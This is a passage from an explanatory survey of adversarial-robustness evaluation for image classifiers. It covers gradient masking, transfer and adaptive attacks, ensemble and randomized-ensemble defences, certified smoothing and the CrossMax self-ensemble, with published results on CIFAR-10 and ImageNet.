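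The successful attack took an ordinary photograph of another class and adjusted the attacked image until the model gave both images matching scores, so its confidence was also normal. The defence had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, but it caught only 17% of the images made by the simpler version of the attack, and none after the attackers also averaged over the noise. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and the study concludes that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

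### When a transferred attack beats a direct one

Testers use transfer attacks for three purposes, and the same result can mean different things in each. One is to diagnose masking. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including attacking another model and using the resulting examples on the target. If transferred examples fool the target more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack must be missing adversarial examples.

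Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, used this method to show that a well-known model was less robust than a direct attack suggested. The model classified images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. An earlier team had adversarially trained it with a one-step attack. Under a direct one-step attack with a budget of 16/256, its error rate was 26.6%. Images made by the same attack on a different, undefended network raised this to 36.3%. Networks without adversarial training showed the normal pattern of more errors under direct attack than under transfer. For an undefended network of the same design, the error rate was 69.6% under direct attack and at most 43.8% under transfer.

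The explanation is that one-step adversarial training has two quite different solutions. The network can become robust, or it can make its own gradient useless, so that the one-step attack finds a point with much lower loss than the worst one in the budget:

$$L(x_{\text{one-step}}) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

Both give a low training loss, but several measurements point to the second. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an undefended network, but only 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the undefended network's, but they pointed in a poor direction because the loss curved sharply around each image.

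Tramèr and colleagues took a random step first, using half the budget, and then followed the gradient. The error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that followed the gradient twice reached 58.3%, so a random first step was more useful than a first step along the network's own gradient. To prevent this false robustness, they trained on examples made with other networks, whose gradients the network being trained cannot affect. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the same problem and instead adds penalties to the training loss.

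Thermometer encoding had shown the same warning sign. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from an adversarially trained network. The gap suggested that the white-box attack was too weak, and a later attack confirmed this by breaking the defence.

### Attacking a simplified copy

A transfer attack can also be one stage of an adaptive attack. The tester removes or replaces the part of the defence that masks the gradients, attacks this simplified copy, and tests the original on the resulting images. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, did this to a self-ensemble by replacing its unusual voting rule with a plain average in the copy. The transferred images lowered the self-ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.0% to 32.6%, before any further improvements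 to the attack.

Such an attack works because the surrogate is almost the same model as the target. An independently trained network is a much worse surrogate, even if it has the same design. The developers of k-Winners-Take-All had called transfer from an independently trained copy the strongest black-box attack, and relied on it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reply that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they typically can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. If a developer claims 45% and the transferred examples fool the model on 40% of images, the other 60% don't fool it, so the attack can't disprove the claim even if it is false. Attacks with dozens of surrogates have improved on this success rate since 2020, but any attack with a limited success rate has the same problem with sufficiently low claims.

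### Attackers who have only public models

Sometimes the threat is itself a transfer attack. If a company keeps its model private and attackers can practise only on public models, the company wants their attacks to transfer poorly, so transfer success is a legitimate thing to measure.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, measured transfer attacks on five detectors of faked faces, with a budget of 9/255. PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time when the attacker had the detector itself and 89.8% when the attacker had a detector of another design. On faces from a dataset that the detectors had not trained on, attacks made using a detector of another design succeeded 66.7% of the time. That last figure counts every attacked image that a detector got wrong, and the detectors were already much less accurate on the unfamiliar faces, so the attack may not have caused all of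 these errors.

On familiar data, adversarial training with PGD examples from several detectors cut the success rate of attacks transferred between detector designs from 68.7% to 14.4%, averaged over three kinds of attack. On the unfamiliar faces, it cut the rate only from 55.8% to 54.1%, and training with one-step examples raised it to 66.0%. So even a claim limited to transfer attackers may hold only for the data in the test.

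An attacker who doesn't know a network's details may also learn them later. Carlini and colleagues follow a rule from cryptography that a system should be safe even if its design is public. They allow a defender to keep some information secret if it is easy to replace and can't be extracted by querying the system. A network's weights don't fit this description well, because retraining is expensive and an attacker who can send queries can train an imitation, as Papernot and colleagues did with Amazon's and Google's classifiers.

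### Why low transfer does not mean robust

A defence that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box attackers, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. The invented figures below show what a tester can conclude from different combinations of results. Each figure is a defence's accuracy under attack, and all four imaginary defences classify 90% of clean images correctly.

| Defence (invented) | Direct PGD | Transferred | Adaptive | What follows |
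|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 57% | Robust accuracy is at most 57%, and the results are consistent with real robustness |
| B | 60% | 80% | 5% | Almost no white-box robustness, and the direct attack missed most adversarial examples |
| C | 70% | 45% | 10% | Masking was evident before anyone ran the adaptive attack |
| D | 2% | 80% | 2% | Almost no white-box robustness, although these surrogates rarely produce a working attack |

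Defences A and B have the same results in the first two columns, including 80% under the transfer attack. Their results differ only under the adaptive attack, so a developer who doesn't run it can't know which of the two defences they have.

For defence C, the transferred attack does more damage than the direct one, so the direct figure of 70% is too high. The right figure at that stage is the share of images the model still classifies correctly under both attacks. That share could be as high as 45%, if every image that fools the model in the direct attack also fools it in the transferred one. It could be as low as 25%, if the two groups of images don't overlap, because the direct attack takes 20 points off the original 90% and the transferred one takes 45.

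Defence D is the clearest example of a model that isn't robust even though attacks don't transfer to it. It is also realistic, because Wang and colleagues' undefended networks behaved the same way at small budgets. Transferred attacks mostly failed against them, but direct attacks would have succeeded almost every time.

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, produced a similar case by changing only the learning rate. They trained ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked them with a transfer attack using ten surrogates and with Square Attack, limited to 500 queries to the target. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255. At a learning rate of 0.1, a single network had 0% accuracy under the transfer attack and 26% under the query attack. At 0.0001, it had 48% under transfer but only 13% under queries. A tester who ran only the transfer attack would have seen a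 large improvement, even though the model had become easier to attack with queries.

Their explanation is that a low learning rate makes a model's loss more irregular. Its gradients agree less with those of a smooth surrogate, so attacks built on the surrogate transfer badly. But an irregular loss also tends to put adversarial examples closer to the image, where a search that queries the model finds them sooner.

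Zimmer and Karame then searched 100 combinations of settings for each training setup to find those that did well against both attacks. The best single network kept 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Adversarial training did 18 points better against transfer and 38 points better against queries, at almost the same clean accuracy, though it took far more computation. The tuned network's figures are also an optimistic measure of its robustness, because the query attack was limited to 500 queries, a tenth of what AutoAttack allows, and neither attack used the target's gradients.

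### Testing the attack

A tester has to look for faults in the attack as well as in the defence. The simplest check is to run the attack for longer. The original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All used 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues note that restarts alone can often lower accuracy by ten points or more. Adding steps isn't enough by itself, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off after a few steps, so testers should vary the step size too.

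Random defences need repeated runs, and the tester has to say what counts as a success. Suppose a defence misclassifies an attacked image half the time. The probability that it gets the image wrong at least once in ten tries is 99.9%, but the probability that it gets it wrong all ten times is only 0.1%. Athalye and colleagues used the stricter rule, which requires every try to succeed, in some tests and still broke the defences. Zhang and colleagues ran each test ten times and reported the mean and the spread. They also attacked images that the model had misclassified before the attack, because a random model may get the same image right on the next run.

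Attacks can have bugs too. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report overstated how badly the attack broke the defence. The attack ran in several stages, and it limited each stage's change to 8/255 from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. The changes could therefore add up, and the final ones were up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the error. For the corrected version, one program saved the attacked images to disk, and a separate program compared them with the original images and tested them on the original defence.

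The most informative check is to attack a model that is certain to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build one from the defence itself:

1. Take a test image and keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Sample random points well inside the budget around the image, and others exactly at its limit.
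3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups, and check that it does so perfectly. Every point at the limit is now an adversarial example for the image.
4. Run the original attack on this new model and record whether it finds an adversarial example.
5. Try random guessing with about as many queries. If guessing succeeds too, the test was too easy to say much about the attack.

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the defences involved, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. When Zhang and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluation of the self-ensemble, the attack found the planted examples only 60% of the time. A failure shows that the attack can't be used to distinguish a weak defence from a strong one, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak.

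The method depends on replacing the last layer, which is easy in ordinary classifiers. Generative classifiers have no such layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues warn that an equivalent test for them may be hard or impossible to build.

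## Do ensembles of separate models resist attack?

How much an ensemble can gain depends on how similar its members' gradients are, and the linear approximation behind transfer puts a number on it. Suppose N models classify an image correctly by the same margin m, the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its closest rival. Write g_i for the gradient of model i's margin, and suppose all these gradients have the same length ‖g‖. An attacker who faces one model can close the gap by moving an L2 distance of m/‖g‖. The ensemble averages the scores, so its margin is also m, but its gradient is the average of N vectors. If those vectors are perpendicular to one another, then

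$$\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\Big\|_2 = \frac{\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

and the attacker has to move √N times as far. Three members make the model about 1.7 times harder to attack, and a tenfold gain needs 100 members. If all the gradients point the same way, the average is as long as each of them and the ensemble gains nothing.

Real ensembles fall between these cases. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of c, the required distance grows by a factor of

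$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c + (1-c)/N}}$$

which for positive c never exceeds 1/√c, however many members there are. With a cosine of 0.2, five members give a factor of 1.67, a hundred give 2.19, and the limit is 2.24.

The gain can be even smaller than √N. Under a majority vote, the attacker needs to fool only just over half the members. With perpendicular gradients, fooling k members takes √k times the distance needed to fool one, so five models gain a factor of √3 (1.73) by voting, compared with √5 (2.24) by averaging. Under the L∞ norm, the gain can disappear altogether. Two gradients are perpendicular if they involve entirely different pixels, but an L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change both sets of pixels by the full amount at once.

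### Combining different defences

Some early ensemble defences relied on components designed to differ from one another. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks that broke three such defences by taking every component into account.

One was an ensemble of specialists for MNIST. It had two specialist networks for each of the ten digits, one trained on the digits that attacks most often confuse with that digit and the other on the rest, plus a generalist trained on all ten. The idea was that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists together. To make the ensemble unanimous about a wrong digit, an attacker has to fool eleven networks. He et al. managed this on every image, with an average L2 change of 2.50, 81% more than fooling a single classifier took. If the eleven networks' gradients had been perpendicular, the distance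 would have risen by about 230%. The ensemble's real advantage was probably smaller than 81%, because the attack on it had to produce a randomly chosen digit, while the attack on the single classifier apparently only had to cause an error.

Another defence, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. On MNIST, an attacker had to change the image 23% more to fool the combination than to fool the colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to change it less (0.60 compared with 0.95). An image that gets past the combined detector nearly always also fools the colour-reduced branch, so the search for attacks on that branch alone must have missed smaller changes that would have worked.

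The third combination used three detectors that other researchers had developed separately, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it as adversarial. This increased the L2 change needed to fool the system on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 for an undefended network to 0.18. The gain was small because attacks transferred between detectors. Examples made to evade either of two detectors also evaded the third more than 90% of the time, although examples made for the third evaded the other two only about 20% of the time.

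He and colleagues call all these changes small, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but generous for MNIST, where the attack on feature squeezing changed a typical pixel by about 17% of its range. Their conclusion that combining weak defences doesn't produce a strong one also rests on combinations with few kinds of component. *ATHENA* (2020) argues for using many more. It trains each classifier on a different transformation of the data and suggests that these weak defences complement one another as their number and variety grow. Under the formula above, this can happen only if the added members lower the average cosine.

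### Training members to differ

Four well-known methods try to bring it down during training.

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) trains the members of an ensemble to agree on the correct class but to spread the remaining probability over the wrong classes in different ways. If one member's second choice for a picture of a cat is "dog" and another's is "frog", an attacker who pushes the image towards "dog" should have less effect on the second member. ADP acts on the members' predictions, so it affects their gradients only indirectly.

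GAL, the gradient alignment loss, penalises similar gradients directly. In outline, the members minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L_i(x,y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i<j} \cos\big(\nabla_x L_i,\; \nabla_x L_j\big)$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A weakness of this approach is that it controls the angle between two gradients only at the training images. If the loss curves sharply, the gradients may point in quite different directions a short distance away, where the attack ends up. TRS therefore adds a second penalty that makes each member's loss smoother, so that the angle measured at the image still holds nearby.

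DVERGE targets the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues identified as a cause of transfer. It generates images that exploit the features one member relies on, and trains the other members to classify those images correctly. This penalizes each member for relying on the others' fragile features. DVERGE is also a form of training on attacked inputs, although the attacks come from other members.

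### What stronger attacks found

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020, including ADP. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) then tested all four methods in *MORA* and gave two reasons why standard attacks overestimate their robustness.

The gradients of these ensembles can be small for two reasons. One is gradient masking, which occurs because the ensembles average their members' probabilities, and those barely change while a member is very confident. The other is that training makes the members' gradients diverse, so they partly cancel in the average, as they do when an attacker averages many surrogates.

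Yu and colleagues also noticed that an attacker doesn't need to fool most of the members. Suppose three of eight members give the wrong class a probability of 0.99, and the other five give the correct class 0.55 and the wrong class 0.40. The average probability is then 0.62 for the wrong class and about 0.35 for the correct class, even though five of the eight members are right. In their experiments, fooling about three of eight members was often enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and about two when it averaged scores.

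Their attack, MORA, gives each member a weight at every step. If k_m is member m's margin and k_E the ensemble's, the weight is

$$\lambda_m = \frac{\partial k_E}{\partial k_m}$$

which measures how much the ensemble's margin shrinks when that member's margin does. Members that the attack has already fooled get a weight of zero, so it spends no further effort on them. The attack then follows a mixture of the weighted members' gradients and the gradient of the whole ensemble, after rescaling the scores so that high confidence can't hide the gradient.

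The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of eight small networks that average their probabilities. The budgets are L∞ limits for pixel values from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.01 is about a third of the usual 8/255, and 0.03 is just below it. The figures for the earlier evaluation come from the defences' developers, except for TRS, which Yu and colleagues retrained.

| Method | No attack | Earlier evaluation, 0.01 | MORA, 0.01 | MORA, 0.02 | MORA, 0.03 |
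|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 93.5% | 20.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 92.5% | 56.3% | 27.4% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| TRS | 73.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 91.7% | 59.6% | 55.6% | 16.9% | 2.3% |

With the smallest budget, AutoAttack put GAL's accuracy at 37.5%, ten points too high, so even a good general-purpose attack can miss much of the weakness of an ensemble with diverse gradients. At close to the usual budget, none of the four methods keeps meaningful robustness. This is roughly what the √N argument implies, since eight members with perpendicular gradients would resist changes only about 2.8 times as large as a single undefended network can, and such a network resists almost nothing.

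DVERGE does best and is the only method with a lasting gain. Its high figure at 0.01 barely drops under the stronger attack. Yu and colleagues attribute this to training on the members' adversarial examples, which resembles adversarial training and requires about five times as much computation as ADP.

Robustness also depends on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs. At the smallest attack budget, the same eight DVERGE networks kept 60.5% accuracy when they averaged scores, 55.6% when they averaged probabilities and 46.1% when they voted. Voting was the least robust method for most of the ensembles, even though it alone forces the attacker to fool at least half the members.

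### Smoother members share more errors

One way to make a single network more robust is to limit how fast its output can change. A function f is L-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

for all pairs of inputs, so a small L means that small changes to an image have small effects. Designers can enforce this layer by layer, by limiting how much each layer can stretch any input.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, found that this helps ensembles less than it helps their members. They trained sets of three ResNet-18 networks with different limits and measured transfer among the members. Their measure counts only images that both networks F and G classify correctly and on which the attack x′ has fooled F:

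$$T = P\big[\,G(x') \neq y \;\big|\; F(x) = G(x) = y,\; F(x') \neq y\,\big]$$

This keeps a weak attack on F from being mistaken for poor transfer to G. As the limit became stricter, each network became more robust, but attacks that still worked on one were more likely to work on the others.

They think this happens because strict limits leave the networks with fewer ways to solve the task, so the networks become more alike. They also prove that an attack on F can increase the difference between the two networks' losses by at most 2Lε. This bound is weaker evidence than the measurements, because a small bound may mean only that the attack does little damage to either network.

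An invented example with three members shows how the two effects combine. Smoothing halves the length of their gradients and raises the cosine between them from 0.1 to 0.4, while margins stay the same. Each member becomes twice as hard to attack, but by the cosine formula the extra factor from ensembling falls from 1.58 to 1.29. The ensemble therefore becomes only about 1.6 times as hard to attack as before.

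LOTOS is designed to keep the networks smooth while restoring the differences between them. For each layer, it finds the input directions that one network stretches most, feeds them to the same layer of another network, and penalises the second network if it also stretches them much. Convolutional layers need only a few directions, so the method adds little computation to training. It raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 by 6 percentage points against black-box attacks, and that of earlier ensemble methods by up to 10.7 points when combined with them. The 6-point gain is useful if the model stays private, but LOTOS trains directly for lower transfer between members, just as GAL trained for lower gradient similarity. Testing it with an attack like MORA, which weights the members separately, would show whether more of the gain survives than with GAL.

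### How much comes from adversarial training?

Ensembles do become robust if their members are adversarially trained. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) compared several CIFAR-10 models in *Strength in Numbers* to find out how much of that robustness comes from the ensemble. The models were built from the same type of network, and the perturbation budget was 8/255.

An ordinary ensemble of two networks kept 38% accuracy against PGD with 20 steps, compared with 9% for a single ordinary network, but the ensemble's accuracy fell to 2% with 500 steps. The second network also did not help against transferred examples, on which the ensemble scored 22% and the single network 26%.

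Adversarial training changed the results substantially. After 500 steps of PGD, one adversarially trained network kept 44% accuracy. Two such networks, trained separately and then averaged, kept 47%, as did one wider network with about as many weights as the pair. The best result, 52%, came from two networks trained as a single model. During training, each attack targeted their averaged prediction, and both networks learned to correct it.

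Adversarial training accounts for about 42 points of the 50-point gap between the ordinary pair and the best pair, and combining networks accounts for the rest. The advantage of joint training may be a little smaller than it looks. A four-network version also scored 52% against a 20-step attack, but the strongest attack on it, which used a different loss, reduced its score to 49.7%.

Joint training also changes the individual networks. Grefenstette and colleagues tested the four networks separately and found accuracies of 49% to 79% on clean images, compared with 88% for the whole ensemble. Under attack, the best of the four was 44% accurate. The networks had learned to depend on one another, and the ensemble behaved more like one large network with four branches than like four competent classifiers.

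Adding members doesn't always help, even with adversarial training. Yu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained versions of DVERGE with a perturbation budget of 0.03. Accuracy under attack was 42.7% with three members, 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight. Accuracy on clean images rose from 83.8% with three members to 86.7% with eight, so the larger ensembles seem to have traded some robustness for clean accuracy.

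More recent work still builds on adversarial training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, train three small networks on attacks against the whole ensemble, and make each pay special attention to images on which the other two disagree. Such images lie near the ensemble's decision boundary, where the third network's prediction can settle the result. When training network a, their method measures how far its output on the attacked image is from its output on the clean one, and multiplies this penalty by

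$$e^{\mu\,|h_b - h_c|}$$

where h_b and h_c are the probabilities that the other two networks give the correct class, and μ controls how strongly disagreement counts. A similar term protects accuracy on clean images.

The ensemble kept 51.75% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031. The adversarially trained versions of the older methods kept between 34.7% (GAL) and 44.3% (DVERGE). AutoAttack is probably reliable here, because its results were within about a tenth of a point of MORA's on Yu and colleagues' adversarially trained ensembles that averaged probabilities. ADP, which had 0% accuracy in MORA's test at nearly the same budget, kept 36% once its members were adversarially trained.

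Collaboration contributes less than the comparison suggests. When Li and colleagues removed all their additions and kept only adversarial training of the ensemble, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 59.3% to 56.4%. Weighting by disagreement accounted for less than one point of that drop. Using three different network designs, or adding a fourth identical network, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.0 to 1.4 points. Li and colleagues did not compare the ensemble with a single adversarially trained network of the same total size, so the benefit of using three networks is unknown.

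### Choosing a member at random

A defender can also pick one member of the ensemble at random for each input and use only its prediction. This takes no more computation than running a single model, and the attacker can't know in advance which member the defender will pick.

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues used game theory to argue for choosing a classifier at random. An attacker can study a fixed classifier and find the best change against it, but must commit to a change before a random choice is made. If two networks can each be fooled on an image, but never by the same change, an attacker facing a random choice between them succeeds only half the time. They proved that, for attackers who follow a fixed strategy, a random classifier can beat any fixed one. They then trained random ensembles on CIFAR-10 that appeared to be about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network.

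Despite the proof, a random ensemble can be less robust than one of its members. Suppose a defender picks network A or network B with equal probability. On images where an attacker can fool either network but not both at once, randomising raises accuracy from zero to a half. On images where A is robust and B isn't, using A alone would give an accuracy of one, and randomising lowers it to a half. The defender gains over using A alone only if there are more images of the first kind than the second.

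Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the measured gain came from the attack. Pinot and colleagues had followed the standard advice for random defences and averaged the loss over the members, which with a few members they could do exactly. For linear classifiers with weights w_i, chosen with probabilities α_i, the gradient of this average is

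$$g = -y \sum_{i} \alpha_i \lambda_i w_i$$

where the λ_i are positive numbers that depend on the loss. The attack therefore moves against a blend of the classifiers, and the blend is a classifier that the defence never uses.

An attack that follows the averaged gradient can miss adversarial examples. For example, two linear classifiers might have perpendicular gradients of length 1 and margins of 0.8, with an L2 attack budget of 1. An attacker who moves straight towards one boundary fools that classifier and halves the expected accuracy. Moving along the averaged gradient, which points midway between the two, lowers each margin by only 0.71. This fools neither classifier, so the ensemble appears perfectly robust. If the gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel, leaving the attack with no direction to follow.

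Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, considers the classifiers one after another and keeps a change to the input only if it lowers the expected accuracy. They proved that, for linear classifiers, ARC finds a harmful change whenever one exists and all the classifiers are correct on the original input. They tested random pairs from Pinot and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, using five network designs. With every design, the pair's robust accuracy fell below that of a single adversarially trained network.

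Their argument applies to any method that combines random choice with diverse gradients, because training the gradients to diverge weakens attacks that average them. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) puts four small trainable filters in front of a fixed ImageNet classifier and trains them so that the gradients through different filters diverge, with an added adversarial training term. A ResNet with these filters kept 74.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. The attacker in that test knew the classifier but not that the filters existed, so it was effectively a transfer attack from an undefended copy. Guesmi and Shafique also tested attacks that average gradients over the filters, but these attacks can fail when gradients diverge. Their theorem covers only changes computed on one filter and applied to the others, and an attacker who knows all four can look for a change that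 works on several.

### Defences aimed at transfer attacks

Two other schemes use several models during training but only one to make predictions. One is ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed to fix the false robustness that one-step adversarial training produces. It trains a model on attacked images made using other, already trained networks. Later papers on ensembles use the same name for adversarial training of an ensemble that also makes the predictions.

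Drawing attacks from several other networks also exposes the network in training to a wider range of attacks. On ImageNet, networks trained this way resisted adversarial examples transferred from models not used in training, including examples made with many-step attacks. One of these networks won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences.

Tramèr and colleagues claimed strong robustness only against black-box attacks, and their method gives no reason to expect more. The model trains on images altered in the ways that most harm other networks, so it can still have weaknesses that only a direct attack would find.

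PubDef, proposed by Sitawarin and colleagues in 2023, defends against attackers who can develop their attacks only on public models. It trains against attacks computed on a range of those models. A defender who accepts this narrower aim can avoid the trade-offs of white-box robustness, but loses the protection if the weights leak. Zimmer and Karame's tuned networks also showed that resisting transferred attacks does not guarantee resistance to an attacker who sends many queries.

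### Certified ensembles

A robustness guarantee doesn't depend on how strong the test attacks were. Randomized smoothing provides one by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the majority vote, and it works with either a single network or an ensemble. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) apply it to ensembles of five networks in *CEAR*. They train each network with a different amount of noise and on softened labels from a teacher network. They then combine the outputs either by giving more weight to the more reliable networks or by taking a geometric median, which a minority of extreme predictions can't move far.

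For an image whose most likely class has probability at least p under the noise, the guarantee covers every change up to an L2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. An ensemble can raise p by making the prediction more stable under noise, and a larger p extends the guaranteed distance. This benefit doesn't require the members' adversarial examples to differ, only some of their mistakes on noisy images.

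On CIFAR-10, a single smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 37% at a distance of 0.5, an earlier ensemble method called SWEEN had 46%, and the best version of CEAR had 51%. At a distance of 1.0, the best figures were 15%, 20% and 25%. These gains hold even against white-box attackers, apart from a small chance of error in the sampling, but they require about five times as much computation at prediction time. The single network had trained on noise alone, without the adversarial training that other researchers had already combined with smoothing, so it wasn't the strongest available baseline.

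Sadig and colleagues' attack experiment is much less informative. They report that attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.03 succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 96.6% of the time against the single network. But they tested the single network with a direct, white-box attack and the ensemble with transfer attacks, attacking one member at a time and measuring the effect on the others. CEAR also adds noise to its inputs with the stated aim of obscuring the gradients, which makes a direct attack on the whole ensemble even more necessary.

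The certificates cover few images at the usual attack limit of 8/255 per pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 1.74. At a distance of 1.75, the best version of CEAR certifies 10% of images, compared with 3% for the single network.

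## Can one model act as its own ensemble?

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as one. A self-ensemble is meant to provide the same benefit with less computation by combining several predictions from a single network. In 2024, one self-ensemble appeared to match the best adversarially trained models without being trained on any attacks.

Earlier self-ensembles were simpler. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) describes a network with layers of random noise, which classifies each image many times and combines the answers. In one CIFAR-10 test, combining 50 runs raised accuracy by about 8 points over a single run when the attack was weak, but lowered it when the attack was strong. The drop probably occurs because a change that fools most of the noisy runs makes the combined answer reliably wrong, while a single run is still sometimes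 right.

### Many resolutions, many layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) based the design in *Ensemble everything everywhere* on human vision. An ordinary classifier receives one sharp, still image. The human eye makes tiny involuntary movements that shift the image on the retina, and larger ones that move objects in and out of the sharp centre of the visual field, so the brain receives a stream of shifted and blurred versions of the same object. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that this helps make people robust, citing a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which adversarial examples partly fooled people who saw them only very briefly.

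Fort also objects to adversarial training in general. In his view, it patches failures one by one, by finding images that the network gets wrong and adding them to the training set with the right labels. He thinks there are too many possible images for this to work at higher resolutions or with more classes, and compares it to the guardrails on chatbots, which users keep getting around. "One by one" understates what the method does, since adversarially trained networks also resist attacks on test images they never trained on. But the amount of computation it needs is a real drawback, and Fort said his own approach needs 100 to 1,000 times less.

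The self-ensemble gets its variety from two places, the first of which is the input. The model makes copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds random noise to each, shifts it a little and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then enlarges the copies to full size and stacks them. The network therefore receives twelve colour values at each position instead of three, and classifies the stack at once.

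The second is the network's own layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the output of each intermediate layer, so each layer made its own prediction. When they attacked the final prediction of a ResNet-152, most earlier layers still recognised the original object. Attacks on an early, middle or late layer mainly fooled other layers in the same part of the network.

Each of these attacks targeted a single layer, and the experiment measured how well it carried over to the other layers. The result looks like the low transfer that an ensemble needs, but an attacker who knows about all the layers would look for one change that fools many of them together.

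### The CrossMax rule

Averaging the layers' scores would let an attacker win by making one layer extremely confident in the wrong class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax to prevent this. They borrowed the idea from Vickrey auctions, where the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, so a single extravagant bid doesn't set the price. Write z for the score that predictor i gives class c. The rule has three steps:

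1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score, so that its favourite class gets 0 and the others are negative.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors. For a self-ensemble, whose early layers are less accurate than its late ones, take the k-th highest score instead, for example the third.

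$$a_{ic} = z_{ic} - \max_{c'} z_{ic'}, \qquad b_{ic} = a_{ic} - \max_{j} a_{jc}, \qquad Y_c = \operatorname{median}_i\, b_{ic}$$

In the invented example below, the picture shows a cat, and an attacker has made layer C give "dog" a very high score. Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and frog in that order.

| Predictor | Raw scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 6, 4, 1 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
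| Layer B | 5, 4, 2 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Layer C | 2, 12, 1 | −10, 0, −11 | −10, 0, −8 |
| Combined | 4.3, 6.7, 1.3 (mean) | | 0, −1, −2 (median) |

The plain average picks "dog", while CrossMax picks "cat". The median of the raw scores would also have picked "cat" here, but the subtractions mattered a lot in experiments. With ten separately trained networks and a budget of 4/255, accuracy on attacked images was 4% with the median alone and 22% with the full rule. Reversing the order of the two subtractions gave 0%.

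In the same example, a tiny change to the image leaves the combined score for "cat" at exactly 0, so its gradient is zero, and the score for "dog" depends only on layer B. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore works on layer B alone, and may undo the attack on layer C without noticing. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and describe how the decisive predictor keeps changing as the attacker alters the image. But the rule can defeat a gradient attack even when there are many adversarial examples, because it hides most of the layers from the gradient.

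### The reported results

The table shows the reported accuracy on attacked images for a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. The attack was the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network with four resolutions | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| The same, with layers combined by CrossMax | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such self-ensembles combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
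| The same three, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Best adversarially trained model at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. The headline 72% on CIFAR-10 comes from three self-ensembles from separate training runs, not from one model. It was measured on 128 test images, so its margin of error is about eight points either way.

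Another reason for caution is that Fort and Lakshminarayanan's original results also list the accuracy left after each attack in the suite, and these figures are lower than the headline ones. For the three self-ensembles on CIFAR-100, the lowest is 37.3%, below the best adversarially trained model. The headline figures apparently come from classifying the attacked images once more, and a model with random parts may get an image right on the second try.

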